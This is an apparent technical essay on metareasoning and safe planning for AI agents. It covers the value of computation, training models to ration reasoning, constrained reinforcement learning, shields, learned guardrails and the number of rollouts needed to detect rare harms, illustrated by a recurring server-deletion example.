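The formula assumes that the agent acts as soon as it has run the computation. Usually it could run another computation instead, so deciding how long to think is itself a planning problem. Hay and colleagues describe it as a decision process like the ones that planners solve, except that the states are what the agent has learned so far and the actions are computations. Each computation carries a penalty and changes the agent's beliefs in a way that depends partly on chance. One extra action, stopping, ends the process and gives a reward equal to the expected utility of whichever real action now looks best.

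The value of having beliefs b is then the better of stopping and continuing:

V(b) = max{ maxₐ E(U(a) | b), max over c of [ E(V(b′)) − cost(c) ] }

The agent should stop when no available computation has a positive value, counting whatever it might go on to compute afterwards.

Hay and colleagues prove that an agent following this rule runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. On the server, perfect information is worth 3.996. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.01, the best policy runs at most 400 simulations on average.

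In a particular case the agent may run many more simulations. Suppose one option is known to succeed half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. If simulated successes and failures of the second option keep cancelling out, the agent is no nearer to an answer than when it started, and another simulation is worth as much as the first one was. It should therefore continue, even if it has already spent more than the decision is worth, because stopping would not recover what it has spent. Very long runs of this kind are extremely unlikely.

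Hay and colleagues also tested these ideas on 9×9 Go. Go programs of the time commonly chose what to simulate with a method called UCT, which borrows a rule for choosing among slot machines. The rule steers away from options that look poor because a gambler loses money on every bad pull. But a simulated loss takes no more computation than a simulated win, and the rule doesn't specify when to stop. The researchers modified a strong Go program to choose which moves to simulate by estimating how likely the results were to change its choice. It stopped when that estimate fell below a threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version. The advantage was greatest for medium budgets. When the program had very few simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and when it had plenty, the saved ones added little.

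### Checks that help only in combination

Working out everything an agent might compute later takes a lot of computation, so Russell and Wefald proposed valuing each computation as though it were the last. This gives the one-step formula above, which can badly undervalue computations that are useful only together.

Suppose the agent on the server has two different checks, each of which misses 20% of only copies and costs 0.5. We have seen that one such check is worth nothing, so an agent using the shortcut runs neither and archives the folder for 6. But if the two checks make their mistakes independently, together they miss only 4% of only copies. After two all-clears, the chance of an only copy is about 1 in 25,000, and deleting is clearly better. The expected value is 9.2 before costs and 8.2 after them. The shortcut therefore loses 2.2 by rejecting the first check. (If both checks search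 the same incomplete index, they will miss the same files, and the second adds nothing.)

Hay and colleagues prove that an agent using the shortcut can stop thinking too early but never too late, because whenever the shortcut calls for more thinking, so does the best policy. If the shortcut calls for stopping now and in every state the agent could reach by thinking further, then stopping is best. This guarantee doesn't cover the server example, because after one all-clear the shortcut would call for the other check.

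Judging the value of simulations one at a time can lead to bad choices when a mistake would be very harmful. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, using slow simulations of the damage to each city. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits is so bad that one reassuring simulation could not justify leaving people there, though two or more might. A manager who considers only the value of the next simulation would run none and evacuate the city needlessly. The same problem affects any check for a rare harm that relies on many rollouts, because one harmless rollout seldom changes a choice.

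The shortcut can still work well in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald concede that its assumption is untenable in general, but their Othello program used it anyway. The program examined far fewer positions than an opponent using alpha-beta search, a standard way of pruning game trees, and still soundly beat it. Both programs evaluated positions with the same formula, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

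Callaway and colleagues found a way to reduce the error. The true value of a computation, before subtracting any penalty for computing, usually lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. For the first of the two server checks, these limits are 0 and 3.996, and the two checks together are worth 3.2. Both limits are fairly easy to calculate, so their method estimates the value as a weighted mixture of the two and learns the weights by trial and error. They tested it on a simple task in which an agent could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before making a yes-or-no prediction. The learned rule scored at most about 5% below the best possible policy. Where the best policy gathered more than one piece of evidence, the learned rule did 7% to 36% better than the shortcut.

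### Thinking about how long to think

One objection is that deciding whether to simulate also takes computation. An agent that calculates the value of every simulation may use more computation than it saves. And if it also has to decide how long to work on that calculation, it faces an infinite regress.

The calculation can indeed be very hard. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) give the example of a robot prospecting for metal. It can dig at one of three sites, or not at all:

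| Site | Metal | Chance of finding it | Value if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gold | 1 in 8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | Silver | 1 in 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Copper | 1 in 2 | 2 | 2 |

Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The tests for silver and copper are perfect, while the test for gold is slightly unreliable. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, since only that result could still change its decision. If it doesn't, gold is so unlikely that testing for copper is a better use of the remaining time.

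We can solve this example by hand, but the number of possible testing plans grows very quickly as options are added. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the best first test is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It remains NP-hard even if each option has at most one test with two possible results. Dividing thinking time among several separate problems is also hard, even when the agent knows in advance exactly how much it would gain from each extra minute on each problem. The problem may be harder still if the agent can choose among different tests to learn the state of the world.

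Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion for planners. They show that deciding optimally when to think is harder than the original planning problem, though not vastly harder, and may require solving that problem along the way. An agent able to do that would not need to ration its thinking.

Their planner estimates the value of further planning in time that grows only in proportion to the number of actions. It keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action, lowers these limits as it plans, and favours the action with the lowest limit. To decide whether to plan for another round, it measures how far each limit fell in the previous round and assumes that the next fall will be no larger. It then estimates how likely another action is to overtake the current favourite, and by how much. If no other action could overtake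 it, the estimated value of further planning is zero.

Lin and colleagues tested the method in simulated worlds, each a grid of 100 by 100 cells with winds that push the agent. In one world, the agent stays in place while it plans but is penalized for the time. Following its initial rule of thumb to the goal would incur an average penalty of 1,089, against 104 for the best possible route. Their method did better than every alternative they tried, including planning for a fixed number of rounds at the start, even when they picked the best number for each setting. In another world, the wind carries the agent along while it plans, usually away from the goal. The best approach there is to plan for one to three rounds and then move, and the new method gained little. The agent sometimes drifted into a cell it had never visited, where it had no record of earlier improvements to base an estimate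 on, so it planned again and drifted further.

They also tried predicting the combined benefit of several rounds of thinking, which should have reduced the one-step error, but this made performance worse because errors in the predictions accumulated.

The regress therefore rules out perfect metareasoning, but metareasoning can still be useful. An agent can apply a rule that takes little computation without first working out whether it is worth applying, just as people do. Whoever builds the agent can test beforehand which rules work, which is the part that takes a lot of computation.

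### When the agent underestimates a danger

A more serious problem is that the agent judges a check's value by what it already believes. Suppose the true chance that the folder holds an only copy is 1 in 1,000, but the agent thinks it is 1 in a million. The agent then values a perfect check at 0.02. If running the check reduces the outcome's value by 0.1, the agent skips it and deletes the folder, which is really worth −10 on average. Checking first would have averaged 9.9, almost 20 more. Tuisov acknowledges the general point that an agent with a wrong model can misjudge which computations are worthwhile.

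Simulating before every action avoids this mistake if the simulator includes the danger that the agent has missed. Rational metareasoning can also avoid it if the agent accounts for uncertainty in its risk estimate. Suppose the agent assigns a 90% probability to the risk being 1 in a million and a 10% probability to it being 1 in 1,000. The average risk is about 1 in 10,000, which makes the check worth 2.0, a hundred times as much as before. A planner that ignores its uncertainty will therefore run too few checks. Modest uncertainty is enough to justify a check that takes little compute before an action that could do serious damage, but not before scrolling down a page.

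### Teaching language models to ration their reasoning

Language models often reach better answers if they first write out their reasoning, but every word takes time and money. Developers can train a model to judge when reasoning is worth writing, without calculating its value each time. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues gave an early example in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024). They scored each piece of written reasoning by how much it raised the model's probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. The model wrote four attempts at each question, and they trained it on the ones that scored above average. After five rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as one trained with a similar method that rewarded only correct answers, but it used 146 tokens per answer instead of 215. It also reasoned less on easy questions than on hard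 ones.

Reasoning models now write much longer chains of thought, so shortening them can save more computation. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. A small reasoning model used an average of 6,210 tokens per problem on the Minerva benchmark and solved 30.1% of the problems. After training with a method called SAGE-GRPO, it used 3,735 tokens and solved 33.8%, so much of its earlier reasoning hadn't helped. On another benchmark in the same comparison, however, four other methods cut the reasoning by around 40% or more but lost between 1 and 3 percentage points of accuracy.

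Reasoning models also tend to persist with hard problems where people give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests that a person who fails quickly may have judged that more work has little value. But people may expect the same improvement from another minute of thought as the models do and find that minute more of a burden, so the models' persistence doesn't necessarily mean they are misjudging their chances. To measure how much further reasoning helps, the paper proposes giving a model randomly chosen budgets on the same problem and recording how often it succeeds.

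Planning too often can worsen the performance of an agent that takes many steps, as well as waste effort. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) identify three drawbacks of making a new plan: it uses tokens, causes delay, and makes the agent's behaviour unstable if its plans keep changing. They tested a language model in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game, and in a search task on a network of connected points. In both, planning at intervals worked better than planning before every action or never planning. They then trained a smaller model to choose when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 games in which a larger model planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then practised with a penalty for the tokens it used on plans. It learned to make a plan, carry it out and replan when necessary, and reached difficult goals more consistently than a model trained without plans.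 The game waited while the model was thinking, so delay did not affect the results. There would be more reason to plan sparingly in settings where delay matters, such as driving.

The closest test of this question is a study of when to call a simulator, *When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tested models that answer questions about a scene from a photograph, such as what would be on the left after turning around. Using a world model to generate pictures from other viewpoints for every question raised accuracy from 62.0% to 66.6% but took about 30 times as long. The pictures were unnecessary for 54% of the questions and helpful for 14%. If the model had used them only when they led to the right answer, it would have scored 75.3%, so the pictures turned a right answer into a wrong one on nearly 9% of the questions.

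Yu and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide when to call the world model. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each imagined movement subtracted 0.1. A wrong answer given without calling the world model lost an extra 0.5, so a short simulation was the safer choice when the answer was uncertain. Without that penalty, the scoring would have favored skipping the simulation whenever the answer was likely to be wrong anyway. *Thinking with Imagination* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports that such rewards can lead the model to stop using the simulator altogether or, if they include a bonus for using it, to use it too much.

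In the main comparison, a separate model answered the questions, and the systems differed in how they decided what to simulate:

| Who decides when to simulate | Accuracy | Average calls to the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no simulation) | 59.3% | 0 |
| Fixed rule (always simulate) | 66.7% | 12.34 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, untrained for the task | 68.0% | 0.64 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, untrained for the task | 61.3% | 1.81 |
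| 7-billion-parameter model, trained | 69.3% | 3.03 |

The larger model and the trained smaller model both did better when they chose when to simulate than when they always simulated, and they made at most a quarter as many calls to the world model. The untrained smaller model did worse, so choosing when to simulate helps only if the model chooses well. The smaller model called the world model more often after training, so a model that learns when to simulate may end up simulating more.

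A planner can apply the lesson of the server check within a single rollout, since a more accurate prediction is useless if it leaves the choice unchanged. In *DeepJEPA*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a world model for simulated robots that can refine its prediction of each step up to four times. The planner imagines many action sequences, keeps the best few, and generates new ones that resemble them. Jin and colleagues prove that refining the predictions can't affect which sequences the planner keeps if twice the largest change in any score is smaller than the gap between the scores of the worst sequence kept and the best one discarded.

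On five tasks, refining every prediction four times never gave better results than making each prediction once. A version that learned when to refine averaged between 1.00 and 1.26 passes per step. It did better than every fixed number of passes on four tasks and matched the best on the fifth. It used most of its extra passes when the robot was touching or moving an object, which is when small errors matter most. But the gains were modest. The largest was from 74.0% to 77.3%, or five more successes in 150 attempts, and the researchers reported results for whichever stopping threshold worked best on the test itself.

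Current models seem to be worse at deciding which of several problems deserves attention. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with points stated for each question and one token budget for the whole exam. A sensible candidate would look for questions worth many points for little effort. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ran short of tokens before the end. On the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. The effort a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and just 0.11 with its points. Asking the models to plan their time spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth more points.

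For an agent that has to ration its checks for harm, the points correspond to the harm a mistake would do. An agent that behaved like these models would examine its first few actions closely and have few checks left for a deletion near the end of the task.

An agent may do better if it decides what to think about as a separate step. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly chooses its next piece of work before starting it. In tests with three frontier models on four benchmarks, this agent did better than the same model working directly in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, and kept improving at budgets where the direct approach often levelled off.

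## The case for settling caution in advance, in training or design

An agent that has already learned which actions are dangerous doesn't have to decide during a task which ones to simulate. On this view, developers should run most of the simulations before releasing the agent. It can then act quickly by following a cautious policy or passing its actions through a shield.

One argument for settling caution in advance is that many decisions can share the same simulations. Suppose training a cautious policy takes 10 million rollouts, and copies of the agent then make 100 million decisions. That is one rollout for every ten decisions, while a planner that ran 100 rollouts before each decision would need 10 billion in total. Another argument is speed. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that planning at run time may be too slow for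 controlling a robot, and that a planner that considers only the next few steps can do poorly on tasks that require looking further ahead.

### Reward with a limit on harm

Researchers often state the goal of safe reinforcement learning as a constrained decision process. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, describe this as a decision process with a second score. Each step t brings a cost cₜ, which measures harm, as well as a reward rₜ. The designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost, and the agent looks for the policy that will

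maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

Suppose the agent on the server earns 10 for deleting a folder and 6 for archiving it, and incurs a cost of 1 if it destroys an only copy. Each deletion then has an expected cost of 1 in 1,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per folder, the best policy is to delete one folder in ten at random and archive the rest. This policy earns an average of 6.4 per folder and exactly meets the limit. A limit on expected cost therefore controls how much harm the agent does overall, but each folder it deletes still faces the full risk of 1 in 1,000.

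Many training methods enforce the limit with an adjustable penalty. They subtract λ times the harm from the reward, raising λ while average harm is above the limit and lowering it while average harm is below. In the example, λ settles at about 4,000, because deleting is then worth 10 − 4,000/1,000 = 6, the same as archiving. The designer has to decide how much harm to allow, and training finds the penalty that enforces that limit.

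### Real and imagined accidents

The agent still has to find out what causes harm. A model-free agent, which learns from experience without a world model, usually has to cause some accidents before it can learn to avoid them. An agent with a world model can simulate many of those accidents instead.

The world model needs its own source of information about accidents, though. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) explain in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that learning an accurate model requires experience of dangerous states, but an agent could avoid all of those states only if it already knew where they were. Developers can avoid this problem if they have a good simulator or records of earlier accidents. Otherwise the agent will have some real accidents during training, and imagination can only reduce the number.

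### How large a penalty has to be

Thomas and colleagues' Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) trains a policy on short imagined rollouts and penalises it for reaching unsafe states. An engineer specifies which states are unsafe, such as a robot lying on the ground.

In some other states, disaster hasn't happened yet but can no longer be avoided, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. Thomas and colleagues call these states irrecoverable. They assume that disaster follows within a fairly small number of steps, H*, of entering one. For the car, H* is the time it takes to stop.

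SMBPO treats an unsafe state as a trap, in which the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. To find out how large C must be, we can compare the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most the maximum reward, r_max, for H* steps, followed by −C forever. After a safe action, it can avoid the trap forever and earn at least the minimum reward, r_min, at every step. The safe action is therefore always worth more if

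C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

The required penalty grows quickly with H*, because discounting shrinks a distant disaster. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the formula gives:

| Steps until disaster (H*) | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.73 |
| 500 | 151 |
| 1,000 | 23,163 |

The engineer's definition of an unsafe state can therefore determine whether a short rollout detects the harm. Suppose the server's state counts as unsafe only when an auditor asks for records that no longer exist. That may happen thousands of steps after the deletion, beyond the reach of a ten-step rollout. If the state counts as unsafe as soon as no copy of the records exists, it becomes unsafe one step after the deletion. A short rollout can then detect the harm, as long as the world model keeps track of copies.

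Thomas and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an imperfect world model. Their model predicts a set of possible next states, and they call it calibrated if the set always includes the true one. The planner assumes the worst state in the set will occur. If some action is still worth at least as much as receiving r_min forever, then the action with the highest value is safe. When the agent is far from anything it has seen, a calibrated model may have to include so many possible states that no action meets this condition, in which case the theorem does not apply.

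The proof also assumes a world without chance. An appendix sketches an extension to chance events, but the extension works only if disaster is more likely within a fixed number of steps after a dangerous action than it could ever be after an acceptable one. The appendix's definitions rule this out, so in the usual case no penalty is large enough to make the extension work.

The program that Thomas and colleagues tested differs from the one in the proof. It works as follows:

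1. The agent runs its current policy for one episode.
2. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state from all the data so far.
3. The program recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen.
4. It imagines ten steps ahead from states that the agent has really visited.
5. It updates the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined data.

The program averages the networks' predictions because assuming the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore. Nothing ensures that the networks are calibrated, either, so the guarantee doesn't cover the program.

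In the tests, three simulated robots had to move forward without falling, and a fourth had to do so without its head touching the ground. Thomas and colleagues plotted each method's reward against its running total of violations. SMBPO matched or outperformed four model-free safety methods, with a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm without the penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations. A larger penalty reduced violations further but slowed learning. SMBPO still had some accidents in the simulator that stood in for the real world, because it started with a random policy and no knowledge of falling.

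### SafeDreamer and SafeDojo

SafeDreamer extended this approach to robots that see through a camera. Its world model compresses each image into a short code and predicts how the code, the reward and the cost will change. Huang and colleagues built versions that search for a safe sequence of actions at every step. Because this search is slow, they also built a version that trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts and then acts without searching. A network called a cost critic estimates future costs from the current state to account for harm beyond the last imagined step.

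SafeDreamer was tested on five tasks in which a simulated robot had to reach a target, press a button or push a box without hitting obstacles. The version that acts without searching earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns from imagined rollouts, and reduced safety penalties by 94.3%. The robot always started in a safe place, so it could have avoided all penalties by standing still. Even so, earlier methods either needed a great deal of training to reach zero penalties or never reached zero on some tasks.

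Neither way of using the world model was always better. When the obstacles moved, searching at every step earned more reward, perhaps because the planner could predict where they were going. In the box task, the robot did best by wedging its head into a gap in the box and pushing. The trained policy discovered this, but the planners that searched at every step struggled to find it, probably because they considered too few action sequences and each was too short. Training a policy in the world model can therefore produce skills that a brief search misses.

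*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the approach to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. Its world model is a video generator. For each group of tasks, the researchers trained it on 1,500 attempts recorded in a simulator, half of which included a collision. The policy then practises entirely in generated video, trying 16 sequences of movements from the same starting point. One network scores each video for progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. Training averages the 16 highest probabilities in each sequence and adjusts a penalty weight like λ to keep this average below 0.2.

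The table shows how often each method completed a task without touching an obstacle. All the methods started from the same model, which had learned to imitate collision-free demonstrations.

| Method | Obstacles near the target, as in training | Obstacles along the path, new to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.00% | 43.38% |
| Imitation plus a filter that corrects actions at run time | 28.50% | 30.50% |
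| World model, no limit on collisions (WMPO) | 44.88% | 46.12% |
| Limit on collisions, no world model (SafeVLA) | 45.00% | 49.50% |
| SafeDojo | 53.25% | 49.62% |

When obstacles were placed as in training, SafeDojo beat the next-best method by more than 8 percentage points. The run-time filter did worse than no filter, so checking each action beforehand doesn't necessarily help. On a real robot arm, SafeDojo completed 70% of attempts safely across five tasks, more than any rival, although the number of trials was small. The arm learned only from collision-free demonstrations, so it didn't have to damage anything during training.

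The penalty for collisions still needed tuning. On one task, safe completions rose from 38% to 58% when the researchers raised the penalty's starting value from 0.1 to 0.2, then fell to 26% at 0.6. The penalty adjusts during training, but the training was too short to correct a poor starting value. The robot's real risk may also exceed the limit even when the predicted risk is below it.

### Shields

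A training method that limits expected harm usually leaves some chance of a bad action. A shield can rule such actions out if its designer knows enough about the world. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before training begins. They need a precise statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the surroundings can behave. The statement can cover sequences of events as well as single states, such as by requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

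The computation treats safety as a game between the agent and its surroundings. At each turn, the surroundings may do anything the simplified model permits, and then the agent responds. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, whatever the surroundings do. It therefore blocks actions that cause harm immediately, as well as actions after which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding harm.

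Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and braking slows it by 1 metre per second each second. It would cover 9.5 metres in the first second of braking, 8.5 in the next, and so on, stopping after 50 metres. The shield therefore has to make the car start braking more than 50 metres from the edge, before anything has gone wrong.

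A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the agent has chosen and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, it interferes as little as possible, leaving the agent free to learn any policy that never breaks the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the shield protects regardless of how the agent learns or how much it has learned. For that protection to hold, however, the simplified model must include everything the real surroundings might do.

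On the server, a shield that prevents the agent from deleting anything it hasn't archived would always protect the records. But it would also block deletion after a search had shown that another copy existed. The shielded agent would earn 6 per folder, whereas an agent with a free and perfect search would average 9.996.

A designer may not be able to write down what counts as dangerous. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead has a person judge which states are dangerous and trains several networks to imitate those judgments. Before each action, the agent imagines the next few steps under its current policy. If the networks predict too high a chance of catastrophe at any step, a planner replaces the action. Looking ahead matters when the agent can't escape danger at the last minute, as in a task where a puck accelerates too slowly to avoid a barrier once it gets close.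 Xu and colleagues report that their method led to fewer catastrophes than rival methods in simulated tasks.

Designers may also lack a reliable model of the environment. One shield for Atari games uses a simulator of the game, but in the worst case it must try every possible sequence of actions. With all 18 joystick actions, looking five steps ahead means trying almost 1.9 million sequences. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a learned world model instead. Its shield runs the agent's policy in the model many times and calculates the proportion of runs that stay safe. If that proportion is high enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes over.

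Such a shield can still miss a danger just beyond its horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot approaching a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid. With a horizon of two steps, the robot doesn't foresee the acid until it is already on the belt and can't get off. Their solution is a safety critic, which learns from experience that the belt itself is dangerous. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, calls such critics crucial for looking further ahead without longer rollouts.

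A learned model makes a shield possible in many more settings, but it replaces the strict guarantee with a probabilistic one. By Goodall and Belardinelli's formula, 738 rollouts are enough to estimate the chance of a violation to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, if the model's error at each step is small enough. In Atari games, their shield led to far fewer violations during training than other safety methods did. But it runs its simulations at decision time, so it loses some of the speed gained by settling caution in advance.

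### When refusing to act is unsafe

A shield needs a safe action to fall back on. Many guardrails for language models simply refuse when they detect danger. That works if the danger is that the model will explain how to build a bomb, but not if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, because the car will keep moving. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a guardrail that both detects danger and steers away from it.

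Their method comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines such as aircraft stable. It begins with a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. The safety value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(sₜ) ]

V measures the closest the agent will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid it. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. Because V is a minimum over time rather than a total of rewards, many good moments can't offset one terrible one.

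Pandya and colleagues trained a small, 1-billion-parameter language model in a simulator to estimate this value for each action. The model, ReGuard, acts as both a monitor and a recovery policy. It lets an action go ahead if the estimated value is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest estimated value. ReGuard learned from consequences in training, so unlike SafePred, it doesn't describe an action's consequences before judging it.

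A shopping test shows why a monitor needs to look beyond the next action. The task was to bring a seven-item cart worth $469.89 within a $50 budget, with time to remove five items before checkout. Without a guardrail, an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B began by removing items that cost $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so each looked like progress. But after the third, the cheapest pair of items it could still end up with cost $50.99, so it could no longer meet the budget. It finished with a cart worth $118.98, while ReGuard finished with one worth $40.94. ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training.

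Driving was harder for general-purpose models. In this test, each system read a description of the car's position and the obstacles, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
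| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The small model in the third row learned from another language model's judgements of whether each action was safe, while ReGuard learned from what happened in the simulator. The comparison therefore supports training on outcomes. It is weaker evidence of how ReGuard would compare with the best current models, because the general-purpose models tested date from 2025 or earlier and GPT-5 had little chance to reason.

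Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard, without retraining it, to protect three other driving agents with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and it raised the success rate of all three. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, that they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which isn't an option for a real car. Cars using it reached the goal no more often than unprotected cars did. Adding a separate recovery policy helped little, because the classifier predicted only one action ahead and so often detected danger too late.

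As a monitor, ReGuard flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail to save the car. It overestimated its ability to recover, so it sometimes let the agent go too far.

In a final test, ReGuard could only advise the driver, a role played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who ignored any advice that didn't seem urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers told ReGuard which way the car should turn, so this tested its ability to persuade more than its judgment.

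### Situations missing from training

The main objection to settling caution in advance is that it covers only situations that developers thought of or that came up in training. If every old backup in the training simulator had a second copy, the agent would learn that deleting backups is safe. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a policy trained on imagined experience can keep the world model's biases even when it no longer uses the model.

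SafeDojo's results give some support to the objection. With obstacles placed as in training, it completed 14 percentage points more tasks safely than imitation alone. With obstacles along the path, which it hadn't met in training, the gain was 6 points, so some of what it had learned carried over. But its lead over SafeVLA, which has no world model, shrank from 8.25 points to 0.12, so the advantage of practising in imagination almost disappeared.

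Rules can also change after training, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail works for one fixed definition of failure. The guardrail also requires a simulator that reliably shows when harm has occurred, and many tasks for software agents don't have one.

Simulating at decision time doesn't solve all of this, because a world model that has never learned about sole copies will also fail to predict the danger. Simulation helps when the world model contains knowledge that the policy didn't learn, or when details of the present case matter, such as the email about the audit.

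One reply is to combine a cautious policy with brief simulations at decision time. Latyshev and colleagues do this in their SPOWL system, which has a policy trained to keep safety violations near zero and a planner that simulates three steps ahead, then uses value estimates for what follows. The agent follows the plan only if the plan's first action looks at least as rewarding as the policy's and no less safe. Otherwise it follows the policy.

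Under this strict test, a cautious policy on the server would archive the folder, because archiving carries no risk to the records. If a check fails to spot an only copy 10% of the time, a small risk remains even when it finds nothing, so the agent would still archive, although deleting would be worth more on average. It would delete only if the check ruled out any risk.

The planner also needs a standard for which imagined sequences are safe enough to consider. Latyshev and colleagues found that a strict fixed limit on predicted cost stopped the robot from exploring and learning, while a loose one led to many more violations. SPOWL instead requires a sequence to look at least as safe as the policy's own imagined sequences on average, so the standard tightens as the policy improves.

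The table shows average reward and cost per episode on four tasks after 5 million training steps. A robot has to reach a target in three of the tasks and press buttons in the fourth.

| Task | SPOWL: reward, cost | SafeDreamer: reward, cost | Planner that ignores safety: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach target | 26.9, 1.5 | 12.0, 10.3 | 27.5, 52.3 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 33.4, 103.3 |
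| Car, reach target | 31.3, 1.0 | 6.6, 0 | 34.8, 51.2 |
| Four-legged "Doggo", reach target | 19.0, 0.3 | 1.1, 0 | 27.9, 72.6 |

SPOWL caused little harm while earning much more reward than SafeDreamer, which in these tests often avoided harm by achieving very little. SafeDreamer worked from sensor readings here, whereas Huang and colleagues obtained most of their results with camera images. The reward a safe agent gave up varied by task. SPOWL earned nearly as much as the unsafe planner in reaching a target with the simple robot, but less than a third as much in pressing buttons.

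Latyshev and colleagues also tried using only the policy or only the planner. The planner did well when the robot's movements were simple to predict and when it had to push an object past hazards. The policy learned faster with the four-legged robot, whose body is harder to model. Switching between them generally worked better than using either alone, and the planner supplied more than 60% of the actions.

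The low costs in the table are for agents that had finished training. While learning to reach a target with the simple robot, SPOWL averaged 133 units of cost per 10,000 steps, or about 66,500 over all of training, compared with about 257,500 for the planner that ignored safety. Combining the two kinds of caution cut the harm by roughly three quarters, but a robot that learned this way outside a simulator would still have many accidents before it became safe.

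## How many simulations it takes to notice a rare harm

All three views depend on simulations that reveal the harm, whether the agent runs them before acting or its developers run them during training. The example so far has assumed that the agent on the server knows the folder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding an only copy. A real planner seldom has such a figure. Its world model may imply the right odds, but they depend on many smaller chances that nobody has combined, such as the chance that someone moved the originals and the chance that a nightly copy failed. The planner has to estimate the odds by running rollouts and counting how many end badly.

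### Seeing the harm once

Suppose each rollout of the deletion uses a new, independently drawn scenario and ends harmlessly with probability 0.999. The probability that n rollouts all end harmlessly is then 0.999ⁿ. For 100 rollouts this is 0.905, so the agent sees no harmful deletions 90.5% of the time.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once, the agent needs 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

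n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

so it needs 2,995 rollouts. For any small probability p, the answer is close to 3/p.

| Chance of the harm | Chance that 100 rollouts miss it | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 36.6% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | about 3 million |

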